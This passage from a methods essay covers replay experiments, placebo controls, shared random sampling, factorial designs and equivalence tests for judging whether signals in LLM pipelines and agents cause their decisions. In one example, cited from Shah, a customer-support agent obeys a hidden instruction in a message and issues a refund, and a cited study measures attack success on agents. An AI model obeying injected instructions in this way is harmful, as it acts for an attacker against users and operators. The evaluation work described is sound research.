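| 34 | Look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| 42 | Change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

For the first row, the calculation is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8. The one placebo success means the worker could occasionally recover after sending the faulty email, perhaps by writing a second one.

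In the last row, the new refund amount made it impossible for the worker to pass, because the checker requires every refund to be correct to the cent. In the placebo runs, which kept the original refund, the worker passed three times out of five. Without those runs, the new amount would seem to have made no difference, because the original run and the changed runs all failed.

The placebo results at steps 42 and 43 differ because a replay from step 42 lets the worker write the email afresh, whereas the placebo at step 43 sends the faulty one again. Using the step-42 placebo as the baseline for the new email would have halved its measured effect, from 80 points to 40.

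Five continuations per arm is a small sample for a single case. If the new email had made no difference, six successes in ten runs would still split 5 to 1 between the arms, one way or the other, about 5% of the time. This run also isn't typical, because Canale and Soulis picked it as the one the models disagreed about most. For an average over all 62 runs, though, five continuations are ample. Using only one of the five changed a model's overall result by 3.2 points on average, much less than the uncertainty from having only 62 runs.

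### Why calibration gave a lower figure

Canale and Soulis report another spontaneous success rate, only 3.5%, from the calibration that decided which failures to include. They started with 78 failures on tasks that the worker had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. For each one, they went to the first irreversible action, such as a refund, and replayed it unchanged five times. They kept the 62 failures in which the worker succeeded at most once.

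The two figures differ partly because they concern different steps. By the first refund, the worker has usually read the documents and done its calculations, so it may already have made a mistake. A randomly chosen step can come earlier.

The other reason is selection. The researchers used the same five replays to choose the failures and to calculate the 3.5%. Suppose a failure has a true spontaneous success rate p. Among failures that pass the test, the expected success rate in those five replays is

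p / (1 + 4p)

With p = 0.3, a little over half of such failures would pass, and those would show a success rate of about 14%. They would pass partly through bad luck in those five replays, and their success rate would average 30% in new ones.

Selection probably isn't the whole explanation. If every failure had a true rate of 27.7% at the first irreversible action, those that passed would still show a rate of about 13%. Separating the two causes would require running new placebo replays at that action after the selection.

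A side experiment gives a clearer example of chance failures. The researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and found only three tasks that it failed at least twice in three attempts. In placebo replays of these failures, it succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. A replicator who selects cases because they failed should therefore run new placebo replays for the experiment instead of reusing the ones that guided the selection.

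### Deleting documents without a placebo

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used replay on a much larger scale to test which documents a search agent needs. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. The researchers deleted one document the agent had read, restored the search up to that point and let the agent continue. They repeated this for every document it had read, which gave 23,322 observations from 1,000 sampled questions.

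One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early passage gave her name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A reader with only that passage can't answer the question, but the agent needs her name for its next search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such a document "bridge evidence".

They measured each document's usefulness in two ways. Static usefulness was how much the document, on its own, improved another reader's answer. Causal usefulness combined how much deleting the document worsened the final answer and the next search, and how many extra searches the agent then needed. The rank correlation between the two measures was practically zero (−0.026). The researchers classed 35.7% of the observations as bridge evidence, which was useful to the agent but not to the other reader.

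Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this percentage adds nothing to the correlation. Documents had no static usefulness in 96.7% of observations and positive causal usefulness in 36.85%. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.967 × 0.3685 = 35.6% of observations.

The paper reports no placebo replay, in which all ten documents stay in place. The researchers compared each run after a deletion with the original run in the log. They set the temperature to 0 and kept the hardware the same, but they acknowledge that this doesn't make a language model fully repeatable. For example, a restart alone changed a quarter of the texts from Rane's small model. Some replays might therefore have produced a worse answer or an extra search even without a deletion, and the method would have attributed that change to the deleted document.

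Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect this noise to matter little over so many observations. That is reasonable for an average, because random gains and losses tend to cancel. The average changes were small. Deleting a document improved the answer by 0.0225 on a scale from 0 to 1, improved the next search by 0.0482 and added 0.13 searches. The median change was zero on all three measures.

Noise doesn't average out in a count of documents above a threshold. If half of the untouched replays differed from the log, and half of those differences counted against the replay, 25% of the documents would appear useful even if none were. Only a placebo replay can show how much of the 36.85% comes from noise.

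Noise also pulls a correlation towards zero. Suppose the true correlation between static and causal usefulness were 0.3, but nine-tenths of the variation in the causal measure came from chance. The measured correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.1, or 0.09. A value near zero could therefore mean that the two kinds of usefulness are unrelated, or that the causal measure is mostly noise.

A second version of the analysis replaced the reader with scores from two search-ranking methods. Among the 9,600 observations on which the two methods agreed, 27.2% were bridge evidence, compared with the 27.1% expected under independence. The correlation was again near zero, but this doesn't settle the question because the causal measure was the same as before, including any noise in it.

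Another of the paper's results is at least consistent with a noisy measure. If bridge documents work by supplying names for the next search, their names should appear in that search especially often. They appeared 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for names from documents that the researchers classed as useless. The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant names in bridge documents and call the test inconclusive.

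A placebo replay with every document in place would measure the noise from running the agent again. But deleting a document also shortens the prompt and moves the later documents up one place. To measure the effect of those changes, the experimenter could delete a document unrelated to the question. The Lingle passage may well be necessary, but showing this would require the agent to fail more often without it than in either control.

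### Using the same random numbers in both arms

The replays described so far draw new random numbers for each continuation. An operator who controls the sampling can instead use the same numbers for the changed run and the placebo, so that chance affects both in the same way.

The *Gumbel-max method* does this for language models. For each possible next token i, with probability pᵢ, the computer draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it:

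gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

It then picks the token with the largest value of ln pᵢ + gᵢ. This selects each token with exactly its own probability, so the model behaves in any one run as it would with ordinary sampling. But the operator can now save the numbers gᵢ and reuse them.

Suppose pipeline A's decider chooses between the single tokens "accept" and "reject", and the saved numbers are 0.2 for "accept" and 1.5 for "reject". With a high score, "accept" gets ln 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.09 and "reject" gets ln 0.1 + 1.5 = −0.80, so the claim passes. Changing only the score, from high to low, gives "accept" −2.10 and "reject" 1.39, so the claim fails.

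Over many pairs of runs, the results are:

| Verdicts in the two arms | New random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with either score | 9% | 10% |
| Accepted only with the high score | 81% | 80% |
| Accepted only with the low score | 1% | 0% |
| Rejected with either score | 9% | 10% |

The effect on acceptance is 80 points in both columns. With shared numbers, 80% of verdicts change, compared with 82% with new numbers, where some of the changes are due to chance. Two placebo runs with shared numbers never differ, so the flip rate doesn't include baseline disagreement, as it normally would.

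Sharing numbers can also save runs. The variance of the difference between two verdicts is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

With new random numbers, the last term is zero. With shared ones, it is usually positive, because a draw that favors acceptance in one arm tends to favor it in the other. In pipeline A, sharing reduces the variance only from 0.18 to 0.16. The reduction is much larger when the decision is uncertain and the effect is small. If a higher score raised the chance of acceptance from 45% to 55%, sharing would cut the variance from 0.495 to 0.09, so the experiment would need less than a fifth as many runs.

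If the log includes the random numbers from the original run, a placebo replay should reproduce the original verdict exactly. Any difference then points to a fault in the restoration, such as a missing document or a new model version.

Sharing random draws between the two arms works best for short outputs. When a decider writes a paragraph before its verdict, the arms may diverge after a few words. The tenth draw then applies to different sentences in each arm, so sharing it achieves little. The operator also has to control the sampling directly, which most providers don't allow. Setting the same seed isn't always enough, because the software may use the random numbers in a different order when other requests arrive.

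Using the same random numbers in both arms can also lead to a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. If pipeline A rejected a claim with a low score, the Gumbel-max method gives an 80/90, or 89%, chance that the same random numbers would have led to acceptance with a high score. Another sampling method could draw a single random number and accept the claim if the number is below 0.9 when the score is high, or 0.9 or above when the score is low. The acceptance rates would still be 90% and 10%, but every claim rejected with a low score would be accepted with a high one. Acceptance counts from the two arms can't be used to choose between 89% and 100%. The average effect is the same under both methods, so a replicator can report it without assuming what would have happened in a particular case.

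### Whether a forced value acts like one the pipeline produced

In a replay, the experimenter sets the score, but the causal claim is usually about scores the scorer produces itself. As in the crossover design, they have to assume that both kinds of score have the same effect.

Chen, Chen and Luximon (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search*. They study models that search a large photograph for a small detail and repeatedly choose between answering and taking another look. From the same saved state, they let the model continue once with each choice and compare the results, after subtracting a small penalty for the extra look. The state can be restored exactly because each look is a crop of an unchanging image. Of 883 extra looks tested this way, only 279 (32%) improved the result by more than the penalty.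 Of 979 decisions to answer without another look, 918 (94%) were right.

They use the same comparison to train models. The two continuations draw their random numbers independently. The researchers prove that the difference between the continuations is correct on average under certain conditions, including that the model continues after an imposed choice just as it would have if it had made that choice itself.

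A separate decider meets this condition if it receives exactly the same input in both cases. The condition is less likely to hold when one model writes both the score and the verdict. The provider may hide part of the model's reasoning, in which case the operator can't restore it. The operator may also have to enter the new score as a separate message, which the model could take as a correction from a user.

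Even when the condition holds, the result may apply only to an unusual situation. Suppose the model writes that neither laboratory was independent, and the operator then forces a score of 1. The model might reject the claim because the score contradicts the comment. It might have done the same if it had written the 1 itself, but it would almost never write a 1 after that comment. The replay therefore gives little information about ordinary cases, in which a 1 follows favourable comments.

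If the scorer's output varies, an operator can test the assumption by resampling the scorer from the same state until it gives the weak reports a 1 on its own. The operator then lets the decider continue and compares the acceptance rate with the rate after an imposed 1. The two messages must be identical except for their source, so if the scorer also writes a comment, the imposed message must include the same comment. In pipeline A, both rates would be 90%. If the rate after the imposed 1 were only 60%, the decider would be responding to some trace of the intervention, and the replay would understate the effect of a high score.

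## Later steps, backup routes and joint causes

When a replay changes a signal just before the decider, only the decider has to run again. For an earlier signal, the operator must also choose what to do with the stages in between, and that choice can change the answer.

Suppose pipeline A starts with an extra stage that writes a title for each claim, and no later stage reads the title. As in the earlier replay example, the scorer makes new errors on each run. By chance, it gave the strong reports for the water-filter claim a low score, and the decider then rejected the claim. To find the stage responsible, the operator redraws one stage at a time, which means that stage produces a new output and every later stage then runs live.

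| Step redrawn | Chance of rejection | Fall from the recorded run | Chance of rejection in the placebo | Effect against the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 82 points | 18% | 0 points |
| Score | 18% | 82 points | 90% | 72 points |
| Verdict | 90% | 10 points | 100% | 10 points |

A new title leads to a new score only because the scorer runs again. This makes the title appear to matter as much as the score in a comparison with the recorded run. The apparent effect disappears in a comparison with the placebo replay, which also reruns the scorer.

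The placebo for one step is the same as redrawing the next step. For example, putting the low score back and rerunning the decider redraws the verdict. If the operator already redraws every step, the placebo comparison needs no extra runs.

### The latest step that still matters

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that resamples the steps of an AI agent's failed run and compares the results with the recorded outcome. Resampling an early step also resamples the later ones, so the tool selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, rather than the step with the largest effect. Shah calls this step the point of commitment.

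In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund the money, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. A new decision might prevent the refund, but the confirmation comes too late to affect it. The rule is meant to find the last point where the run could still have gone well.

The answer depends on the number of runs, even when the pipeline doesn't change. With enough runs, the interval for any effect above zero will exclude zero, however small the effect. In the water-filter case, a redrawn verdict is an acceptance one time in ten. If the interval is the middle 95% of bootstrap results, it excludes zero once at least four redrawn verdicts are acceptances. With 20 runs, the chance of that is 13%, so the rule usually selects the score. With 100 runs, the chance is 99%, so the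 rule almost always selects the verdict.

An operator can avoid this by setting a minimum effect in advance, such as 20 points, and selecting the latest step whose whole interval is above that minimum. With more runs, the selection will then settle on the score.

### Rerunning later stages or holding them fixed

Rerunning the later stages measures the total effect of a change, while holding their outputs at the recorded values measures only the direct effect. Strengthening the text in pipeline A has a total effect of 64 points and a direct effect of zero. Someone who asks whether better laboratory reports help a claim pass needs the total effect.

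Holding a later output fixed can also create a contradiction, such as a new score of 1 next to an old summary that calls the evidence weak.

Another option is to rerun the later stages with their original random numbers. A new title would then lead to the same score and verdict as before, so its effect would be zero without a separate placebo. Shah suggests sharing random numbers between runs to isolate a step's direct effect, but leaves this for later work because it is hard once the two runs contain different text. Strictly, rerunning the later stages this way would still measure a total effect, because they can respond to the change.

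*STAR* (Wang, Liao and Wu, 2026) reruns later stages to repair a faulty diagnosis. It checks AI agents that look for the causes of failures in microservices, large applications built from many small programs. The agent works in four stages: collecting evidence, listing hypotheses, analysing how the fault spread and reporting a decision. STAR corrects the output of one stage, keeps the earlier outputs and has the agent regenerate everything after it. For example, if the agent looked at too short a period, STAR extends the period and the agent redoes its hypotheses, analysis and report. Correcting only the report would leave it based on incomplete evidence.

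STAR selects the *earliest* stage at which a correction raises its audit score by a set margin, which is the opposite of Shah's rule. Choosing the earliest stage makes sense for repair, because an early error can make every later stage wrong. But the published formula compares the repaired run with the original one and has no placebo. In the water-filter case, the same method would usually select the title, because one new title is followed by an acceptance 82% of the time, and at least one of three new titles is followed by an acceptance 99% of the time.

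On a public benchmark, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, STAR raised the mABC agent's share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 37.2% to 56.2%. This is good evidence that the repairs help, but weaker evidence that STAR finds the faulty stage, because regenerating the later stages may have fixed some diagnoses by itself. Wang and colleagues also assessed the choice of stage with a language model that saw STAR's answer before judging it.

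*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as causal if any of three replacements turns a failed run into a success. If rerunning the later steps without any correction rescued a run one time in five, an irrelevant step would be counted as causal 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. On three of its four benchmarks, the paper used a model to predict the outcome instead of rerunning the later steps.

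### When either signal is enough

Suppose a decider receives a score and a separate checklist, and accepts a claim if either is favourable. The water filter has a high score and a complete checklist. If an operator only sets the score to 0 or only clears the checklist, the decider still accepts the claim because the other input is enough. Testing the inputs one at a time therefore shows no effect of either, even though changing both leads to rejection.

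The operator can detect this by starting with a low score and an empty checklist, then checking that either raising the score or filling in the checklist is enough to produce an acceptance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about components inside neural networks and adds the opposite case. If the decider requires both signals, removing either one causes a rejection, but restoring only one has no effect. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), an automatic search that tests such a pair by restoring parts in turn discards the first part as irrelevant and ends up with only half of the mechanism.

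Philosophers of causation call the case where either signal is enough *overdetermination*. In a standard example, two marksmen fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. A simple test of whether the victim would have died without a given shot therefore implies that neither marksman caused the death. In a related case, *preemption*, the second marksman fires only if the first one misses.

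One well-known response is Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 account of actual causation, which Bonagiri and colleagues cite as an inspiration. Roughly, an event can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it once certain other things were held at suitable values. If the checklist is held empty, acceptance depends on the score, so the score can count as a cause of the water filter's acceptance. But a replicator who reports only "the score caused the acceptance" leaves out what matters most to the manufacturer, which is that in the actual case the claim would have passed even with a low score.

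### Self-repair in language models

Language models contain backups of this kind. In a seven-billion-parameter model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) disabled single attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this also happens when researchers disable a single attention head, one of the smaller units in a layer. The repair is imperfect and noisy, but it can hide much of a head's importance.

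*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup routes conceal in a well-studied case. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the early model GPT-2-small should continue with "Mary". Three main attention heads help to write the name, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. The researchers measured the margin by which the model favoured the right name over the wrong one.

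Removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had hidden about twice as much damage as the first test had shown. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

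Their method for finding backups is simple enough to use on a pipeline. They measure the effect of removing each candidate, first with the main heads present and then with them removed. The candidates whose effect grows most are the likely backups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, this method scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the average score was 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads.

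*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of the apparent repair after a signal is removed comes from parts that were already working against that signal, rather than from a backup that responds to the loss. Suppose a decider adds up points, some of them from a score, and a second stage always deducts half of what the score contributes. If the score is worth 10 points, removing it also removes a deduction of 5, so the total falls by only 5. The second stage appears to compensate for the loss, although it is following the same rule as before.

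Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers weakened and reversed that signal in steps and measured how 81 later units responded. The responses of 68 units followed a sloping straight line over the signal's natural range. Of these, 52 worked against the main signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well, although the researchers note that another smooth curve might too. They studied mainly one task with a one-word answer, so the explanation may not cover every kind of self-repair.

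An operator can look for the same difference by weakening a pipeline's score in steps. A backup that switches on only when the score is missing should produce a jump, while a standing deduction should produce a gradual change. Restoring the saved state won't prevent either kind of compensation, because both happen within a single run. The monkeys with silenced brain areas, by contrast, took a few hundred trials to adapt.

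### When a failure needs two errors

Suppose a pipeline wrongly accepts a claim only if the retriever misses an unfavourable report and the scorer gives a high score. Both errors occurred in the recorded run. When the operator redraws either step, that step's error recurs with probability 0.3, independently of the other step.

| Steps held at their recorded outputs | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
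| Both | 1.00 |
| Retrieval only | 0.30 |
| Score only | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, which is the total to be explained. Redrawing either step while holding the other fixed lowers it by 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.40, more than the total, because preventing either error is enough to prevent the failure.

If the operator has already redrawn one step, redrawing the other lowers the chance of failure only from 0.30 to 0.09, or by 0.21. Those two effects add up to 0.42, which is too little. The *Shapley value*, originally a way to divide the gains of a group among its members, averages a step's effect over every order in which someone could redraw the steps. With two steps there are two orders, so each step gets

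(0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455

and the two values add up to 0.91. For any recurrence probability q, each value is [(1 − q) + (q − q²)] / 2 = (1 − q²) / 2.

The figure of 0.70 for each step applies only if the operator keeps the other step fixed. If retrieval comes first and every later step runs live, redrawing retrieval also redraws the score and lowers the chance of failure by 0.91. Redrawing only the score lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61. Shah's latest-step rule would select only the scorer.

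Shah tested the Shapley method on a simulated run with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step. The estimates of 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, which sum to 0.909, were close to the exact values. But Shah validated the method only on synthetic models in which the right answer is known. In a real pipeline, the scorer reads what the retriever found. Keeping an old score after a new retrieval could create a combination that the pipeline would never produce, and the Shapley value would include it in the average.

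A Shapley value also doesn't measure what a repair would achieve. Redrawing either step alone would prevent 70% of repeat failures, not 45.5%. And it doesn't distinguish a backup from a joint requirement, since each of two signals gets a value of 0.5 whether the decider accepts when either is high or only when both are.

### Removing one document or two

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) compared removing supporting documents one at a time with removing two together, in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Jain and Vedam used 51 questions for which the system had retrieved at least two supporting documents. The small model Qwen-3 8B answered each question with all its documents, without one supporting document, without the other, and without both. They scored the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

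Removing one document lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, and removing the other lowered it by 0.186. Removing both lowered it by 0.493, which is 0.102 more than the sum of the separate losses.

Removing both documents can do much more damage than removing either one, even when the documents don't interact. If half the questions depended only on the first document and half only on the second, removing one document would ruin half the answers, and removing both would ruin them all. A similar split probably explains most of the difference here, because removing both documents lowered a question's F1 by an average of only 0.046 more than the more damaging single removal for that question.

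The averages also imply that removing a document sometimes improved the answer. The more damaging removal must have lowered F1 by about 0.447 on average (0.493 − 0.046). Since the two separate losses add up to only 0.391, the less damaging removal must have raised F1 by about 0.056 on average.

In seven of the 51 questions (13.7%), removing either document alone did no harm, but removing both did. Either document was enough, so each was a backup for the other, although Jain and Vedam call them complementary. If both had been necessary, removing one would have ruined the answer. Backup and joint necessity push the average interaction in opposite directions, so an average near zero could hide many cases of each. The paper gives no confidence interval for this experiment, and removing two documents also shortens the prompt more than removing one.

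### Testing two signals together

Their experiment is close to a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of the values of two or more signals. For a score and a checklist, the operator replays each case with both low, only the score high, only the checklist high, and both high. Let A(s, r) be the acceptance rate with the score set to s and the checklist set to r. The interaction is

I = A(1, 1) − A(1, 0) − A(0, 1) + A(0, 0)

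It equals the score's effect with a complete checklist minus its effect with an empty one. If the decider follows its rule with the same 10% error rate as pipeline A, the results are:

| The decider accepts if | Both low | Only score high | Only checklist high | Both high | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is high | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0 points |
| Either is high | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | −80 points |
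| Both are high | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | +80 points |

If the operator starts with both signals high and lowers each one separately, leaving the other high, the runs fill three of the four columns. With 60 cases and five runs per combination, that would take 900 runs, compared with 1,200 for the full design. The extra 300 runs show whether two signals that seem to have no effect individually matter when both are low.

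Interactions are harder to measure than ordinary effects. If the effects are the same in every case, these 1,200 runs give a standard error of about 3.5 points for the interaction and 1.7 points for the score's effect averaged over both checklist values. The operator would need four times as many runs to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect.

The design also sets both signals from outside, so the measured effect of the score excludes any effect it has through the checklist. To include that effect, the operator has to change only the score and rerun the checklist stage.

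The number of combinations doubles with each added signal. Ten signals have 1,024 combinations, which would take 307,200 runs at 300 per combination. Removing each signal and each pair, plus an intact comparison, requires 56 combinations and 16,800 runs. If the operator already suspects that one signal has a backup, the method of Gong and colleagues needs fewer runs. Removing each of the other nine signals in turn, with the suspected one present and then removed, requires 20 combinations and 6,000 runs, but it can't detect interactions among those nine while the suspected signal is present.

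## When a score may be called causal

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how engineers examine the records of AI agents, finds that most attempts to explain a failure rely on recorded runs, and relatively few involve changing the suspected step and rerunning the rest. Recorded runs alone support only the weakest of five statements people commonly make about a score.

### Five statements and the evidence each needs

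| Statement | Comparison | Control | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score predicts the decision | Acceptance at high and low scores in the logs | Cases that played no part in choosing the score | The two rates are the same |
| The pipeline needs a score to be present | Scorer switched off, against scorer on | Every score fixed at 1, then at 0 | Decisions differ no more than between baseline runs |
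| The score's value affects the decision | Score set to 1, against score set to 0, from the same saved state | The case's own score put back; an irrelevant edit of equal size | Acceptance changes by less than the margin, and verdicts flip no more often than between baseline runs |
| The evidence acts through the score | Weak text with a strong text's score, against weak text with its own score | The score of another weak text | Acceptance changes by less than the margin |
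| The score is the main influence | Effect through the score, against effect by other routes | The same comparison with strong texts as the background | The other routes have the larger effect |

Statements lower in the table make stronger claims, but a signal can satisfy one of them and still fail an earlier one. For example, the accreditation field never varied in the logs, but changing it could still reverse verdicts.

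The experimenter needs three settings to separate the effect of a signal's presence from the effect of its value. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses such a design for models that handle images as well as text, giving the model a correct answer to a sub-task, an incorrect answer or no answer. Comparing the correct answer with the incorrect one tests whether the value matters, and comparing either with no answer tests whether having an answer matters.

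The last statement is the hardest to support, because a decider can use a signal without depending on it. Somov and colleagues concluded that the checklists in their experiments worked as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". Their models averaged 82% accuracy on the fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC without a checklist, so the models often had another way to reach the verdict. Accuracy without a checklist was only 27% on the chemistry grading task.

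### Direction, graded response and specificity

A causal statement is more credible if a higher score raises acceptance, if larger changes have larger effects, and if irrelevant edits have none. These patterns resemble some of the nine features that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed in 1965, during the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that Hill didn't intend them as hard and fast rules. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* quotes his warning that none could "bring indisputable evidence for or against the cause-and-effect hypothesis". Later readers turned the features into a checklist anyway, according to *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*.

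An effect in the expected direction may come from something that changed along with the score, such as the length of its comment. A graded response has the same weakness, since acceptance may rise steadily with the score only because comments grow longer with every extra point. The absence of a graded response doesn't refute the causal statement, since the decider may use a cutoff.

Testing for specificity is more informative, but the result depends on the control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told language models that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer, which raised the share of responses giving that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the same information when they explained their answers. In one model, a direction in the hidden state predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly, and editing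 the state along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels by the same method reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the original direction represented.

In a pipeline, the closest equivalent is a donor message with the same score as the recipient's, because using it differs from the real edit mainly in that the score doesn't change. Even passing such a control may not be enough to show that the score is causal. A fourth model passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, which could explain the result.

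### What a null result needs

An experiment may find no effect because it could not have detected one even if it existed, as with Han and colleagues' steering method, which failed its own check. A drug trial with this problem lacks *assay sensitivity*, the ability to distinguish effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones. This definition comes from a guideline quoted by EFSPI (2024), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry.

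A positive control plants a known effect to test whether the experiment can detect it. In a copy of pipeline B, the operator can add a rule that makes the decision follow the score field in six of 60 cases. Changing the score from 0 to 1 then raises acceptance by 10 percentage points. All six changes go in the same direction, so a sign-flip test gives p = 0.03, just enough to detect the effect. If the experiment misses it, the edits may not be reaching the decider. Planting an 80-point effect would show only that the experiment can detect large effects.

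Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, compared two tests on a benchmark that records whether attacks on AI agents succeed. They planted a defence that lowered the success rate by three points. A test that averaged six runs per arm detected the effect in all 2,000 repetitions. For the agent whose verdicts varied most, McNemar's test on single runs detected it in only 29.5%.

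A null result also needs adequate precision, because it can rule out only effects larger than the design could have detected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this rule. With 60 cases and five runs per arm, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 7 points in a pipeline as noisy as A. If cases differ as much as in pipeline C, the effect must be about 15 points for the same chance of detection.

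*Equivalence testing* then checks whether any effect is too small to matter. The experimenter sets a margin, such as 10 points, and tests two hypotheses, that the effect is +10 or more and that it is −10 or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level supports the conclusion that the effect is between −10 and +10. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within those limits (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

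The margin should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how small a result would still change practice. For the product-claims pipeline, that could be the smallest change in acceptance that would make the operator retrain the scorer.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends fixing the equivalence margin in advance. *PRISM* (2026) used a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the researchers had inspected the main outcomes. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper rightly calls the result exploratory.

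Researchers who cannot justify a margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For an estimated effect of 1 point with a standard error of 2.4, that margin is 1 + 1.645 × 2.4, or about 5 points. Readers can then judge for themselves whether an effect of that size would matter.

### No effect, a small effect and an unclear result

Suppose a high score raises every case's chance of acceptance from 48% to 52%. With 60 cases and five runs per arm, a typical 90% interval would run from about −3 to 11 points. It includes zero and crosses the 10-point margin, so the result would be inconclusive. With 300 cases, the interval would run from about 1 to 7 points, which is above zero and below the margin, so the effect would be real but too small to matter.

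*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tested whether position affected the results of a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users. An experiment with 196 items confirmed that any effect was smaller than 4.5 points. Another experiment had fewer items, so the researchers had to use a bound of 15.2 points, and they called the result unresolved.

*The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a 10-point margin to compare two arrangements of an AI system on 40 tasks. One version of the analysis gave an estimated difference of exactly −10 points and an equivalence p-value of 0.50. If the true difference were also −10 points, more tasks would narrow the interval but not move it inside the margin.

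No experiment of this kind can prove that an effect is exactly zero. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) distinguishes tests for the absence of a *meaningful* effect from methods such as Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for no effect with the evidence for some effect. A pipeline's operator may also be able to inspect the code. If the software never passes the score to the decider or to any other stage that affects the verdict, the score has no effect on it.

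### The protocol in order

1. Write down which of the five statements is under test, along with the signal, values, cases, pipeline version, margin and decision rules. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, froze their prompts, settings and analysis scripts in six stages, each before the models produced any output for that stage. They also logged 17 later amendments.
2. Set aside the test cases and develop the edits on others. Analyse the test cases once. As Eftekharizadeh points out, trying one method after another until one succeeds is a search, and the eventual success isn't evidence.
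3. Run the baseline, varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the reports. In Bounite and Iklassov's experiments, repeating an agent's run with the same hash seed, a number that affects how Python orders some lists, gave identical verdicts. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of them. For one agent, the same defence appeared to lower attack success by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another.
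4. Run the placebo replay and the positive control. Stop if the placebo changes decisions more than repeated baseline runs do, or if the experiment misses the planted effect.
5. Ablate the score by switching the scorer off, then fixing every score at 1 and at 0.
6. Replace scores with those of matched donors, and run the control swaps.
7. Replay each case from its saved state with the score set to 1 and to 0, alternating between the two arms. Check that each edit reaches the decider. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out security tasks, records separately whether each run reached the intervention point and whether it received the intervention.
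8. If the statement is about the evidence, repeat the replay with weak and strong versions of each text, as in the crossover design.
9. Apply the decision rules, and report every signal tested, including those that showed nothing.

For the score's value, with a margin of 10 points, the decision rules could be:

| 90% interval for the effect on acceptance | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 10 | The value affects the decision as expected |
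| Entirely below −10 | The value affects the decision in the opposite direction |
| Entirely between −10 and 10 | Any average effect is too small to matter |
| Crosses 10 or −10 | The test could not tell |

The rules should also set a limit for the excess flip rate, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If the average effect is within the margin but the excess flip rate is above its limit, the value still affects individual decisions.

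The steps may also produce different results, which help locate the cause. If donor messages change verdicts but editing the digit doesn't, the comment is probably responsible. If no single edit has an effect, the replicator should check for a backup route before concluding that the score is irrelevant.

### Repeating the test or testing the claim another way

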